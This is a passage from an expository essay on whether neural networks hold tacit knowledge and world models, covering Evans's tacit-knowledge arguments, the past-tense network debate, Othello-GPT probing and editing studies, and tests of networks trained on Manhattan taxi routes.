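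According to the blog post, this probably does not close the loophole, since someone might invent a grid in which changes to the entries also spread along the rows. Such a grid is possible, but it would have to do much more than the nutrients did. To get from "John is tall" to "Harry is tall" and "Kate is tall", it would have to change the predicate in each entry and keep the name. It would then be treating the entries as made of names and predicates, and it is hard to see why it would still count as a list.

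Wright objects instead that the common causes might show only that the speaker is sensitive to the *forms* of words, and nothing about form guarantees meaning. Alexander Miller, whose *Tacit Knowledge* (1997) defends the constraint, replies that a theory that has to yield the correct meanings of sentences is a theory of meaning, whatever else it describes. This reply seems adequate for Evans's speakers, whom he introduces as people who already understand the sentences. It would not help with a system whose understanding was in doubt. The man in Searle's room, for example, could sort his Chinese symbols by recurring parts, with one card for each part, and pass every test in this section.

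Evans and Davies provide a way to test whether systems that perform identically differ internally, without looking for explicit rules. An experimenter can teach a system one new item and count how many others it gains. She can also interfere with one internal state and see whether the right group of sentences changes. Millière and Buckner suggest using such interventions to study a language model's mistakes as well. If a model gives a singular subject a plural verb, and changing its record of the subject from plural to singular corrects the verb, that is evidence that the incorrect record caused the mistake.

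### A network that learned "went" and "goed"

Children learning English provide a famous argument for rules. At first they use a few common past tenses correctly, many of them irregular, such as "came" and "went". Later they start to say "comed", "goed" and even "camed". By then they can also form past tenses for invented verbs. In a 1958 study by the psychologist Jean Berko, children who had learned to call an action "ricking" would say that someone "ricked" yesterday. Nobody could have taught them "ricked", and adults don't say "goed", so it looked as though the children had found a rule and were applying it too widely. The correct irregular forms return over several years, though one child may use "went", "goed" and "wented" in a single conversation.

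Rumelhart and McClelland wanted to produce the same sequence without a rule. They trained a network to take the sounds of a verb's basic form and produce the sounds of its past tense. The network represented each word as overlapping groups of three sounds, so "came" became start–*k*–*ay*, *k*–*ay*–*m* and *ay*–*m*–end. It coded these groups by general properties, such as a vowel between two consonants. It had 460 input units for the basic form and 460 output units for the past tense, none of which stood for "regular verb" or "add *-ed*". Every input unit was connected to every output unit, and all 211,600 connections started at zero.

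Each output unit adds up the weights on its connections from the active inputs. If the total is *net*, the unit's threshold is θ and *T* is a setting that controls randomness, the unit comes on with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*net* − θ)/*T*)).

When *T* is 1, a unit whose total exceeds its threshold by 2 comes on about 88% of the time, and one whose total falls short by 2 comes on about 12% of the time. After each attempt, the training procedure compares the output with the correct past tense. If a unit was wrongly off, the procedure slightly raises the weights from the active inputs and lowers the unit's threshold. If the unit was wrongly on, the procedure does the reverse.

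The researchers began with ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and the network learned these well. They then added 410 more, of which 334 were regular. For a time the network did worse on the irregular verbs and tended to give them regular endings, as children do. By the end of training it got almost all 420 verbs right.

The mistakes come from how training changes the weights. Training on hundreds of regular verbs raised the weights from nearly every input unit to the outputs for a final *d* or *t*. "Come" shares sounds with many of these verbs, so the same adjustments made the network more likely to produce "comed", until further training on "came" corrected them. A new verb such as "rick" gets its ending from the same connections. The network therefore handled many verbs it had not been trained on, without storing "add *-ed*" as a rule.

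### Objections, and better networks

In a long critique published in 1988, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince pointed out that the network's childlike mistakes appeared just when Rumelhart and McClelland changed the training list from 20% regular verbs to 80%. They found no similar jump in the share of regular verbs in records of children's speech around the time "goed" appears. If Pinker and Prince were right, Rumelhart and McClelland had caused the network's middle stage themselves by changing the list.

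Pinker and Prince also objected that the network received only sounds. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same but have the past tenses "rang" and "wrung", and no network that maps one sound pattern to one past tense can get both right. The groups of three sounds also made it about as easy for the network to learn to reverse every word as to leave it unchanged, though no human language forms a past tense by reversal. The network failed on about a third of the new regular verbs, producing "membled" for "mail", for example. A person who did not know the past tense of "mail" would say "mailed", and Pinker and Prince took this to show that people have a rule that applies to any verb, whatever it sounds like. In Pinker's later theory, people use such a rule to form regular past tenses and recall irregular ones from a memory that works by association, much like the network.

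These objections were mostly sound, but they applied more to this network than to networks in general. In the early 1990s Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman trained networks with an extra layer of units, and these made childlike mistakes without a sudden change in the training vocabulary. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell used a much more modern design, which reads and writes a word one sound at a time and so doesn't need groups of three sounds. It learned nearly all its training verbs, including irregular ones, and produced the correct past tense for nearly all the regular verbs held out of training. A year later Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater compared networks of this design with people on invented verbs. The results varied with the random numbers used to start training, and on average the networks matched people's preferences less well than an older rule-based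 model.

The evidence about people is mixed too. McClelland and Patterson argue that if regular past tenses came from a uniform rule, children should learn the rule suddenly and apply it regardless of a verb's sound or meaning. They report that children learn gradually and that both sound and meaning matter, as one would expect from a network. McClelland was one of the two builders of the original network. Defenders of rules can reply that memory for similar verbs also influences how people use a rule. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had "won", but thought the network had changed the study of language by drawing attention to the statistical structure of what people hear.

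The dispute does establish that a system can produce regular forms for new words without an explicit rule. We therefore can't infer from "ricked" that a child has a rule in their head, though children may still have one. Philosophers disagreed about how to describe such a network. According to *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990), the usual view is that a grammar describes an idealised part of what the network does, but the network has no tacit knowledge of the grammar that would explain its behaviour. The paper contrasts this with a "rogue" model in which one part of the system embodies the grammar. Both kinds of system could give the same results on a test with new verbs.

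Evans's questions about learning and loss are more informative here, and the answers fit neither of his speakers. All the verbs in the 1986 network use the same connections, so a lesson on "pick" also changes how it handles "lick", which wouldn't happen if the network were a list. But the lesson helps "lick" more than it helps "boil", whereas a speaker with a single state for the regular ending would improve equally on both. Lessons on regular verbs also damage the irregular "came", so the sharing goes too far. The network has common causes, but they follow similarity of sound and only roughly match the division into regular and irregular verbs. A contrast between memorised sentences and a compact set of rules leaves out this possibility, which may well be common in networks that learn from examples.

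Large language models raise the same problem at the level of sentence structure. Millière and Buckner report experiments with artificial languages, which let researchers control exactly what a network is trained on. Networks with the standard design for language models scored almost perfectly when they had to put known words into familiar sentence structures, as Evans's second speaker does with a new name. They failed almost completely when the structure itself was new, for instance when a type of phrase that had described only objects in training had to describe the subject of a sentence. Later work traced part of this failure to accidental features of the tests, and the networks improved considerably when researchers removed those features. The difference between new words and new structures could not have shown up in Evans's language, because all its sentences have the same structure.

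### Whether the speaker knows the grammar

Evans did not think that tacit knowledge was knowledge in the ordinary sense. He compared it to the state of a rat that has learned to avoid a poisonous food. We may say that the rat believes the food is poisonous, but this "belief" only keeps the rat away from it. A person with the same belief can combine it with her other beliefs and desires, so she might warn her family about the food or feed it to an enemy. The state behind a speaker's grasp of a grammatical rule is like the rat's, because it helps her only to speak and understand.

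*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that this "isn't any form of knowledge", since it has no connection to the speaker's reasons or concepts. Waights Hickman disagrees. She argues that people speak intentionally and for reasons that depend on what they know about the meanings of words, so a theory on which speakers don't know their language can't give a rational explanation of their speech.

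Her argument is more persuasive for meanings than for the choice between *t* and *d*. A speaker who understands "The bridge is closed" can take another road, warn a friend or doubt the person who told her, so her knowledge of what the sentence means is available for many purposes. Ryle requires something similar even of ordinary facts. He says that someone who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley, but can't use it to work out how far Oxford is from a village on the way, has stored the fact where it is not available. By that standard, most people understand English sentences well but know little about English grammar. A student who reads in a textbook why "liked" ends in a *t* sound learns something she did not know, although she has pronounced the word correctly since early childhood.

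## Othello-GPT: a network that tracks a board it was never shown

Kenneth Li's crow stands for a real network, Othello-GPT, which he and five colleagues trained only on lists of moves. Othello is easier to study than English grammar because its rules are short and exact, while linguists still disagree about which rules describe English. Researchers can therefore compare what they find inside the network with the true position on the board.

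The board has eight rows, lettered A to H, and eight columns, numbered 1 to 8. The game starts with four discs in the centre, black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken straight line of the opponent's discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then turns over the trapped discs. A player with no such move misses a turn, and when neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

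Suppose Black opens with C5. The white disc on D5 now lies between black discs on C5 and E5, so it turns black. White answers with C6, which traps D5 diagonally between white discs on C6 and E4, so it turns white again. The game record so far, "C5, C6", doesn't mention D5, even though that disc has changed colour twice and Black can now play D6 only because it is white.

### Learning legal moves from lists

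Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, gave their network a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre. Each token started as a random list of numbers, so nothing marked C4 as the square below B4. The network holds a list of 512 numbers for each move in a game, and each of its eight layers adds to these numbers, partly by bringing in information from earlier moves. The final list gives a probability for each possible next move.

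The researchers trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on a much smaller collection of championship games. They checked whether the move the network rated most likely was legal. It was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, used a stricter measure, the total probability the network gives to illegal moves. That probability grows during the game and reaches 7.1% by the 58th move.

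To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that open with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02% on test sequences that weren't in its training data. This rules out a stored list of games but not a large stock of narrow rules, because the same small arrangements of discs turn up after every opening.

### Reading and changing the board

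Li and colleagues next trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Simple probes that computed a weighted sum had error rates of at least 20%. The best nonlinear probe, a tiny network with a layer between the input and the answer, had an error rate of 1.7%. Nonlinear probes had an error rate of 26.2% at the same layer of an untrained network, which is better than guessing because even random weights pass on some information about the moves.

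*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe may have computed the board itself, rather than reading it from the network. The result from the untrained network partly answers this concern, since a probe that could work out the flips from any record of the moves should have succeeded there too. But training might only have arranged the record of moves in a way that made the board easier for the probe to compute.

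Interventions provide better evidence. To turn a white disc on E6 black, the researchers gradually adjusted the network's internal numbers until the probe reported a black disc, then let the network continue. They had to repeat the change at each later layer because the next layer otherwise tended to restore the original colour from information they had not changed. They then compared the network's preferred moves with the legal moves on the altered board. If five moves were legal, they took the network's top five and counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error.

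Over 1,000 positions, the edited network made 0.12 errors on average. Without the edit, its choices would have averaged 2.68 errors on the same altered boards. In a harder test, the researchers used 1,000 boards that could never arise in legal play, and the network averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. No training game contained any of these impossible boards, so the network can't have been retrieving moves it had seen played on them.

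### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way". A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that this conclusion depended on the choice of categories. They trained simple probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, whereas simple probes for black and white reached about 75%.

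A little algebra explains the gap. Let *m* be +1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for one of the opponent's. Let *t* be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Then a disc is black when

*m* × *t* = +1,

and white when the product is −1. Suppose the network's activity contains *m* and *t* but not their product. A simple probe can only compute a sum such as *am* + *bt*. The black cases are (*m*, *t*) = (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and over these two the sum averages zero. The white cases are (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), and over these it averages zero as well. No cut-off can therefore put all the black discs on one side and all the white discs on the other. A nonlinear probe can in effect multiply, which is why it succeeded. The figure of 75% also makes sense. About half the squares are empty on average over a game, so a probe that recognised empty squares and guessed the colours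 would be right about three-quarters of the time.

Nanda and colleagues could also edit the board much more simply. For each square they had one list of numbers for "mine", another for "yours" and another for "empty", and they only had to add the right list to the network's activity. When they changed a disc's owner this way, the network made 0.10 errors on average, against 2.72 without the edit. When they removed a disc, it made 0.02 errors on average.

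Li and colleagues looked for black and white discs because that is how people see the board. Whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player making it, so a network that labels discs "mine" and "yours" can use one set of rules for both players instead of the two that black and white would require. Nanda and colleagues concluded that researchers risk projecting their preconceptions onto a network. They gave the example of a neuron whose activity equals the square of the distance between two objects. Researchers might mistake this for an awkward code for distance, when the squared distance is the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity.

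So a failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks a representation. The choice of description also matters for the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, which requires a simple function to read some simple description of the world off the network's activity. Othello-GPT fails that test if the description labels the pieces black and white, but passes if it labels them "mine" and "yours".

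A high score can also mislead if most of the answer is obvious from the list of moves. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) calculated the score one could get by knowing who placed each disc and ignoring every flip. With discs labelled black or white, this method gets 80% of squares right. The simple probe gets only 74%, so it provides no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. With discs labelled "mine" or "yours", the same method gets 81% and the simple probe gets 99%. The network's activity must therefore contain information about the effect of the flips, which is not given in the list of moves.

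Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested whether the network has a second copy of the board. They deleted the activity patterns that their probe relied on and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing among three options. At least at the layer they tested, a simple probe can read only one copy of the board.

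Gareth Evans's question about his language of 100 sentences applies to this copy. The simple probes treat the board as a list of 192 separate facts, from "A1 is mine" to "H8 is empty". In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built a probe that combines a code for each of the 64 squares with a code for each of the three conditions. It still read 99% of squares correctly, with less than 60% as many adjustable numbers. When they used it to change several squares at once, the network made almost no errors. This resembles Evans's speaker who combines words. But edits based on the list of 192 worked about as well, so the experiment doesn't show that the network treats squares and their conditions as separate parts.

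### Many local rules

A person following a game from a list of moves starts with the four central discs and updates the position after each move, flipping discs by the same procedure everywhere on the board. In 2024 four researchers found that Othello-GPT gets from the moves to the board using many separate rules, each of which applies only to particular squares.

Their best-studied example is a neuron in the second layer. A neuron here is a unit that adds up signals from the network's list of 512 numbers and, if the total is high enough, adds a fixed pattern back to the list. This one fires when a player has just put a disc on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". A disc on A4, at the top of column 4, often traps the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. The turn then passes to the other player, and from that player's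 side all these discs are "yours".

A research note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces the steps:

1. When the token A4 arrives, a neuron in the first layer responds to it and helps to switch on the neuron in the second layer.
2. Another first-layer neuron blocks the second-layer neuron unless B4 came earlier in the list.
3. Three attention heads, which are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier moves, carry the news that B4 has appeared. This silences the blocking neuron.

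The rule ignores who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong. In the 50 games the note covers, the neuron fired in the 44 where both squares were occupied when a player took A4, and did not fire in the other six. In seven of those 44, at least one of the two discs belonged to the player about to move. The network's record was right by the fifth layer at the latest in all seven, so other parts of the network had corrected the mistake. Even when the neuron is right, it accounts for only part of the change in the network's record. In the position that led to the neuron's discovery, the rule explained 20 to 25% of the shift in the record of C4 from undecided to "yours".

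Other neurons, mostly in later layers, use the board state to work out which moves are legal. A move is legal if at least one line from an empty square runs through the opponent's discs to one of the player's own, and the researchers counted 1,036 such patterns. A row of eight squares contains 21 stretches of three or more squares, and each can run in either direction, giving 42 patterns. The sixteen rows and columns give 672, and the diagonals add the other 364.

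The researchers found 610 neurons that each detect a group of patterns for a single move almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99 over 60,000 positions. This score falls if a neuron misses cases or fires when it shouldn't. Such neurons in three layers covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 and including neurons that serve several moves raised the share to 90.6%. Coverage of the patterns that matter for play may be higher still, because 76 of the 1,036 are for moves to the four central squares, where nobody can ever play.

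The team's best guess was that Othello-GPT had learned a collection of independent heuristics, although they couldn't rule out a more compact procedure as well. Nanda and colleagues had already seen a sign of something similar. From about the middle of the game, the network often has the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where its board is complete, possibly because most of the remaining empty squares are legal by then and cruder rules are enough. Yet editing the network's internal board in this part of the game still changed its moves as predicted, with an average of 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network therefore seems to use both quick rules and the board.

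### Could it have used a single procedure?

A reader commenting on the 2024 finding doubted that a network of this design could do much else, because information in Othello-GPT passes only from earlier layers to later ones. Suppose the network finishes computing the board after move 20 at the sixth layer. The calculation for move 21 starts again at the first layer, and its early layers can use only the early layers for previous moves, where the board is unfinished. By the time it reaches a layer that can use the finished board for move 20, it should already have finished the board for move 21.

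The man in the room with 64 trays could leave the counters in place and change a few after each move. Othello-GPT has to compute each position from scratch, using the whole list of moves, and it has only eight layers. Nanda and colleagues note that updating the board one move at a time would take about 60 layers, one for each move in the longest game. According to the commenter, the early layers have to rely on facts that are probably true because the certain ones are not yet available. This would explain why the neuron for A4 does not depend on who owns the discs on B4 and C4.

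The same commenter doubted that a uniform rule for spotting legal moves would be any simpler, because the network has to check every square at once and would need a separate copy of the rule for each. Another reader compared the network with a program that checks legal moves in a loop. The processor running the program performs a long series of small local checks. If it performed them all at once, an observer would see no sign of the loop and might take them for unrelated tests.

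These replies show that many local rules can be compatible with a general procedure, but not that Othello-GPT has one. If a short description could generate the whole collection, with a counterpart of the A4 neuron for every edge square and every line, it would be reasonable to call the collection a general procedure carried out in parallel. If each rule has its own quirks, "heuristics" fits better. One well-studied neuron can't settle which. The commenter also admitted not having thought very hard about the alternatives, so the claim about what this design can do is plausible but not proven.

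### Retests and a wider search

Singh and colleagues searched automatically for rule-like neurons. For each neuron, they built a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activity from the answers to a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the position, such as whether E2 is empty. In one of the later layers, these trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

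They then silenced the neurons that responded to one way of making a move legal, for example along a particular diagonal. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that line was present, compared with 0.8% of those where a different line made the same move legal. Evans had suggested looking at such patterns of loss. A player who forgot how trapping works would lose the ability to use any line, but the network can lose the ability to use one line to a square while still using another.

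Even so, the network usually still predicted the move after the damage, so other mechanisms must contribute. More than half the neurons in that layer also did not fit the trees well. Singh and colleagues cite Jim Maar, who described circuits that carry changes in the ownership of squares from one move to later ones and do not take the form of such rules. It is therefore premature to call the network just a bag of heuristics.

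Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven families of language model, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Previous training on ordinary text didn't help much and often made the models worse. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to about 3% to 6%.

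Yuan and Søgaard also found that the internal activity of different models was similar once they had rotated one to line up with another. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. It seems weaker, because the models they compared were trained on only 20,000 games and, on random games, still chose illegal moves between about a quarter and two-fifths of the time. Two networks can also have similar internal activity without either representing the board accurately.

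In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on two games at once. One experiment paired ordinary Othello with a variant in which a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. A probe trained on the ordinary game could be used to edit the network's internal board in the variant nearly as well as a probe trained on the variant itself. In another experiment, both games had the same rules, but the researchers scrambled the names of the squares in one of them. The network's codes for the two boards matched almost exactly after a rotation. The network must use different rules to interpret the two vocabularies, but those rules lead to the same kind of board.

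### Which level should decide

Othello-GPT thus keeps and uses a record of the board, and it computes much of that record with a patchwork of narrow rules. Li's 2023 essay contrasted world models with surface statistics, but both descriptions are true of this network. The A4 neuron illustrates both. It switches on when the symbol A4 has just arrived and B4 and C4 came earlier, and it changes the record of three squares, including D4, a central square that no list of moves ever names.

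The rules are what actually runs in the network, but that doesn't settle whether it has a world model, because every system looks piecemeal if one examines small enough parts. A single cell in a chess player's brain doesn't know chess, and the processor in the commenter's example performs only local checks. If narrow parts excluded a world model, nothing would have one. Describing the network in terms of the board also lets researchers make predictions that they could not make in practice from a list of neurons. If they know that a square has changed from "mine" to "yours", they can say which moves the network will now prefer, even on a board that no game could produce.

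The definition adopted earlier requires a structure that represents both the states of a domain and how they change. The evidence that Othello-GPT represents states is very good, but the evidence that it represents change is mixed. Nanda and colleagues found that the network marks which discs the latest move has flipped, and that subtracting this mark alters its choice of moves roughly as expected. But a mark showing that D5 has just flipped records a single event. The network seems to have no single place that represents the general rule that trapped discs flip, and it applies the rule through many parts that each cover a few squares.

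Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, suggests a test that doesn't require choosing a level in advance. He calls a patchwork shallow if its pieces fail to extend beyond the training examples, and deep if a small set of robust relations continues to govern the system's behaviour when conditions vary systematically. The network trained on random games does well on this test because it responds correctly to edited boards far outside its training. The championship version does worse. Cao and colleagues report that, in tests by Vafa and colleagues, it sometimes accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after another that led to the same board. The two versions have the same design, so the difference comes from their training games.

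The board is therefore the right level for describing what the network represents, and the local rules are more useful for estimating where it will fail and how much training it needs. In Yuan and Søgaard's experiments, models trained on two million random games still chose illegal moves about 8% to 17% of the time. A person can play legally after reading a paragraph of rules, because the rule about trapping discs applies to every line on the board, but a network that learns the lines largely one by one needs many examples of each.

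## Predicting taxi routes without an accurate street map

Researchers found Othello-GPT's board by looking inside the network, but anyone can check a network that gives directions through a city by comparing its routes with the real streets. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. Nearly every turn the networks predicted was legal, yet the maps the researchers drew from their routes contained streets that could not exist.

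### Three sets of directions

Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, where a street is a single stretch from one intersection to the next. Each training sequence contains an origin, a destination, a list of compass directions such as "N NW NE E SW" and a marker for the end of the ride. The networks never receive a map or coordinates. To predict turns reliably, a network has to use the starting point and the turns so far to work out which intersection the taxi has reached.

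The city's taxi records contain pickup and drop-off points but not the routes between them, so the researchers generated the routes. In one set of 2.9 million rides, each ride takes the shortest path between the two points. For another set of 31 million, the researchers added random delays to the streets, like those caused by traffic, before finding the shortest path. The largest set contains 91 million random walks, which start at a random intersection and take random legal turns for up to 100 steps.

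The researchers then tested each network on pairs of origins and destinations that were not in its training data. Between 96% and 99% of the resulting routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible.

### Nearly perfect prediction

The theory behind the study covers any domain with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. For a taxi, the state is the current intersection together with the destination. A network has recovered the structure of such a domain if

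*L*ₙₑₜ(*s*) = *L*(*q*)

for every state *q* and every history *s* that leads to it. *L*(*q*) is the set of all continuations, of any length, that are legal from the state. *L*ₙₑₜ(*s*) is the set that the network accepts after the history, which means that it gives each step some probability.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a network meets this condition exactly when it always correctly classifies each possible next token as legal or illegal. A long continuation is legal only if each of its steps is legal, so a network that classifies every step correctly also classifies the whole continuation correctly. The converse holds because a single token is a continuation of length one.

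It would be natural to conclude that a network which is right about 99% of next tokens has recovered about 99% of the structure. The paper refutes this with a game in which two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full. The only rule is that nobody may use a full column. Now take a predictor that ignores the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7. It makes a mistake only when some column is full. If a column holds *n* discs, it can contain anything from 0 to *n* of them, so the share of boards with no full column is

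(*n*/(*n* + 1))⁷.

This is 99.3% with columns of 1,000 discs and only 13% with columns of three. The predictor has equally little information about the board in both games, but it scores well in the taller one because the contents of the board rarely affect which moves are legal next.

### The same-state and different-state tests

In a column with room for three discs, three drops in a row are legal if the column is empty, but only two are legal if it already has one disc. The shortest sequence of moves that distinguishes these positions is three drops long, so testing only the next one or two moves can't tell them apart.

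By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, for any two different states, some continuation separates them, but it may be hard to find. Vafa and colleagues describe two boards in the column game that four moves can separate, although about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves fail to do so. They therefore designed two tests based on whole continuations.

The same-state test, which the researchers call sequence compression, uses two histories that lead to the same state. In the column game, playing column 1 and then column 2 leaves the same board as playing them in the opposite order. On the map, two routes might reach the same corner with the same destination. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the network after one history and check whether the network also accepts them after the other. If it rejects any of them, the pair fails the test.

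The different-state test, or sequence distinction, uses pairs of histories that lead to different states and gives two scores. Some continuations are legal after only one of the two histories, and recall is the share of these that the network accepts after that history and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the continuations accepted by the network after only one history that are actually legal after only that one.

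The predictor that ignores the board treats all histories alike, so it passes the same-state test perfectly but has zero recall on the different-state test. A network that had memorised each history separately would probably do well on the different-state test but poorly on the same-state test.

The table gives Vafa and colleagues' results for the three taxi networks. The last two columns come from a further experiment in which the researchers replaced some of each network's turns with random legal ones.

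| Training routes | Same-state score | Different-state precision | Different-state recall | Valid routes, 1% of turns overridden | Valid routes, 75% overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with delays | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 74% |

The network trained on random walks recovered the map best on every measure, although all three predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time. Random walks include turns that no sensible driver would take, so they show what is possible from each corner in many more situations. This network also had the most data to learn from, but that is probably not the main reason it did best. The network trained on routes with delays was the same size and went through its data five times, processing about 8.4 billion tokens, compared with 4.7 billion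 for the random-walk network.

A same-state score of 0.50 may reflect a low failure rate on individual continuations. If each of a pair's 30 continuations had an independent 2.3% chance of failing, about half the pairs would fail, since 0.977³⁰ is about 0.5. This network scored 100% when the researchers tested only the next turn.

### Impossible streets and closed roads

Vafa and colleagues drew each network's map by having it generate routes for 6,400 random pairs of intersections and plotting them on the real intersections of Manhattan. They used real streets wherever the route allowed. When a network took a turn that didn't exist, they added a false street, choosing the one that let the rest of the route continue for longest. Even the random-walk network's map has streets labelled north-west that run east, and others that would need flyovers.

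The researchers tested whether a network with the right map could produce such a drawing through occasional slips. They took correct routes and relabelled turns at random, at the network's own error rate. The map they drew from these routes was much closer to the real one. This rules out isolated slips as the explanation, because a route with one wrong label still continues from the right corner. The network could still have a good map but lose track of its position on it, in which case every later turn would start from the wrong place.

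The overridden turns matter more in practice, because they resemble closed roads. The researchers always left a way to reach the destination within 100 moves. When 1% of turns were overridden, the shortest-path network failed on nearly a third of its routes, and at 10% it failed on more than 90%. The network usually finds a good route between two points when it starts afresh. A forced turn leaves it at a new corner after an unusual sequence of moves, and it evidently handles the two situations differently.

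### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues also ran their tests on the two Othello networks from the previous section. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 on the same-state test, with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 1.00 on the different-state test. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the moves with random legal ones, 97% of the first network's games remained legal throughout, compared with only 5% of the second's. Othello-GPT can therefore pass these tests despite its patchwork of local rules, provided that its training games are varied enough.

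The third domain was a seating puzzle for large language models, with three people and three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements consistent with the statements so far. For example, "Anna is in seat 1" and "Ben is in seat 2" leave the same single arrangement as "Anna is in seat 1" and "Carl is in seat 3", so any further statement consistent with the first pair must also be consistent with the second.

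GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed the whole arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on the same-state test and 0.56 for recall on the different-state test. The researchers write that no model scored above 0.4 on the same-state test, although their own results list 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights. All eight models tested are now more than two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform. They do show that a model can solve a puzzle without judging its intermediate stages consistently.

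A later paper, *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025), adapted the two tests to a network's neurons by measuring how much the sets of neurons active after two histories overlapped. In a network that wrote out its intermediate steps, histories leading to the same state activated almost the same neurons, and histories leading to different states activated almost entirely different ones.

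### Where to draw the line

A trained network gives every token a nonzero probability, so the taxi and Othello tests need a threshold. Vafa and colleagues counted a token as accepted if its probability was above 1%. A turn that gets 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after another therefore counts as a failure, but a turn that gets 90% and 2% does not.

The scores depend heavily on the threshold. At 10%, the random-walk network's same-state score is 0.16. At 0.01% it rises to 0.79, with different-state scores of 1.00 and 0.97, which is hard to describe as very far from the true map. At 0.0001% the same-state score reaches 0.99, but recall falls to 0.11 because the network now accepts nearly everything. The researchers are right that no threshold they tried makes the network perfect. Their ranking of the networks is also fairly secure, since the random-walk network comes first on every score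 at thresholds from 10% to 0.01%, but the distance between that network and a true map is much less certain.

A network trained only on good routes also cannot learn whether a missing turn is illegal or just a poor choice. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) raise this problem for chess in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* and call the threshold "ad hoc". They also separate two requirements that the definition of recovery combines. A network is sound if it produces only legal sequences, and complete if it can produce all of them. A taxi driver needs to be sound, but doesn't need to produce every legal route, such as one that circles a block six times.

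Balogh and Jelasity tested soundness without a threshold. Their opponent program plays only legal chess moves and picks those most likely to draw an illegal reply. None of the 24 networks they tested was sound. One network, trained on 16 million human games, chose legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary test games. But the opponent forced it into an illegal move in about 39% of games that began with familiar openings, and in 86% of games that began with 60 random legal moves. The threshold therefore doesn't explain the gap between nearly perfect prediction and a grasp of the rules.

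### A good map and a lost driver

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, the most direct reply to the taxi study, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. They averaged the network's activity at each intersection to get one pattern per intersection, then identified the taxi's position by finding the pattern closest to the network's current activity. For 99.6% of intersections, this method was right at least nine times out of ten.

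The researchers also replaced the network's pattern for the taxi's real position with the pattern for a different corner when the taxi was one turn from its destination. They chose corners that required a different final turn. In 93% of 200 such cases, the network chose the turn that was correct from the new corner. It never did so without the edit, and it did so 8% of the time when the researchers used patterns for random intersections.

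The network's activity also encodes the street layout. For each compass direction, the researchers trained a simple probe on this activity to predict which intersection a turn that way would lead to. The probes were right 89% of the time, even for starting points they had not been trained on. This network has a world model by the definition adopted earlier, because it represents the states of its domain and how they change, and it uses its representation of its position to choose turns. The evidence that it represents how states change is better than it was for Othello-GPT, where no single part of the network seemed to hold the rule for flipping discs.

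The network tracks the direction of the destination in a part separate from its knowledge of the streets. When Beckmann and colleagues removed that part, more than 99% of turns were still legal, but the share of the longest trips that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%.

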